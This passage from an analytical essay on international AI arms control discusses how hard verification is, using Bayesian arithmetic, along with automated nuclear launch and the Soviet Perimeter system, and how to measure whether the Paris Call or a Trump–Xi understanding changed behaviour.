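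A little arithmetic shows how much visibility matters. Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is breaking an agreement. If a breach would come to light with a probability of 90 percent in any year, as it might with a large military base, then after one year without a discovery the estimate falls to:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9 percent

Now suppose the chance of discovery is only 10 percent a year, which may be generous for software. After n years without a discovery, the estimate is:

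0.9ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

It takes seven years to fall below one third, the level at which a fearful government in the earlier arms-race example stopped building. A government is unlikely to wait that long while AI changes. Spies could improve the odds, and so could whistleblowers, for whom the Paris signers promised secure channels, but the parties to a treaty can't count on either.

AI also involves more parties, which makes this worse. Two governments controlled nearly everything that the Outer Space Treaty restricted. Private companies build the leading AI models, and Shaw and colleagues point out that whether and how these companies release a model can directly affect risk. A president who signs a limit on AI has to get the companies to comply, including some that sell to the public in many countries.

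Perry World House argues that people often overstate these obstacles. In its view, the pace of AI research matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb the results, and they do so slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. It adds that because AI comes from the commercial sector, many of the standards and testing methods are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons program. The argument about pace is convincing for nuclear command systems, which officials change slowly and cautiously. It is much less convincing for cheap drones in a war, where a new version may reach the front within weeks. Public testing methods would help negotiators describe a test, but they wouldn't show whether a rival had run it on a secret model.

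### Uses that only fear would justify

The analogy works best where each side would prefer to do without some use of AI but might adopt it if the other seemed about to. Automated nuclear launch is probably the clearest example. A government gains little from being the only one to hand the decision to a machine, because a faster launch doesn't save its cities, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction. It might still automate the decision if it feared a first strike too fast for people to answer.

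In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a partly automated system that could order a nuclear reply if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, but the system they built left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Fear did push the planners toward automation, but they kept humans in control of the final decision without a treaty requiring it, so critics can use the example as well.

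Perry World House expects more from agreements on AI in nuclear forces than from most other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. That view has some support, because a government that keeps humans in charge for its own safety is easier to believe than one that is giving up an advantage. The same motive makes its promise look empty, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom allowed that tangible reassurance about a rival's intentions is worth something. The 2024 statement, a sentence in a summit summary, isn't very tangible. A government that planned to automate its forces could have signed it just as easily, so its rival learned little from the signature. The two militaries would reassure each other more by describing who must approve a launch and what their computers may and may not do before that.

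The race to build more powerful AI may have a similar structure. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is urging its rivals to pursue an unprecedented AI arms control regime. He thinks such a regime may be imperative but will be hard to achieve. A company that wanted to stop regardless of its competitors could do so alone, so the appeal suggests conditional interest. Its rivals may suspect another motive, because a company near the front benefits if everyone stops where they are.

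How much an early agreement on AI could achieve depends on where the danger comes from. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers about competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build AI that matches human ability across most tasks. It examines whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone succeeds, and whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give many more people destructive power. If the race is the problem, two governments that trusted each other a little more could slow down, but they could do much less about dangerous tools that had already spread to thousands of users.

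### What would show that an AI agreement changed behavior

The best evidence of restraint would be a program that a military changed to its own disadvantage. For example, an army might fund a drone that attacks without approval, then field it with an approval step, while its own documents cite the agreement and its officers complain about the delay. Budgets could show some of this within a few years, but the documents may take much longer to appear. Raymond Garthoff published his history of the 1963 ban on orbital bombs in 1980, and if it takes another seventeen years to learn whether an AI agreement worked, the answer will come too late to use.

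The Paris Call offers a quicker test, because some large companies signed it and others didn't. Suppose that outside evaluators had tested 60 percent of the signers' major models before release, and that the share rises to 80 percent in the two years afterwards. That looks like success. But if the share among Google, Meta and the other absentees rises from 50 to 65 percent over the same period, then most of the change would probably have happened anyway:

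(80 − 60) − (65 − 50) = 5 percentage points

Even those 5 points might come from the selection effect, since the companies that signed may already have been planning more tests. With so few companies, chance could also produce a gap of that size. Knowing what each company had planned before November 2026 would help. A single expensive decision might be more persuasive than the averages, for example if a signer held back a model because of an evaluator's findings while a non-signer released one with similar abilities.

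The first test of the understanding between Trump and Xi is whether either military writes it into its orders, with a definition of "major". A later attempt to stretch that definition would suggest that somebody now wanted a weapon the promise ruled out, and that the promise still mattered enough for officials to argue about its wording. If the two militaries went ahead with such weapons and nobody explained why, the promise had probably never mattered much.

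The experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and it may well forbid only weapons nobody intends to build, perhaps machines that choose their own wars. The United States and Russia could sign that without changing any program. An agreement would restrain either country if it accepted a ban on a weapon it had already tested, over the objections of its own armed forces, and then took that weapon out of service.
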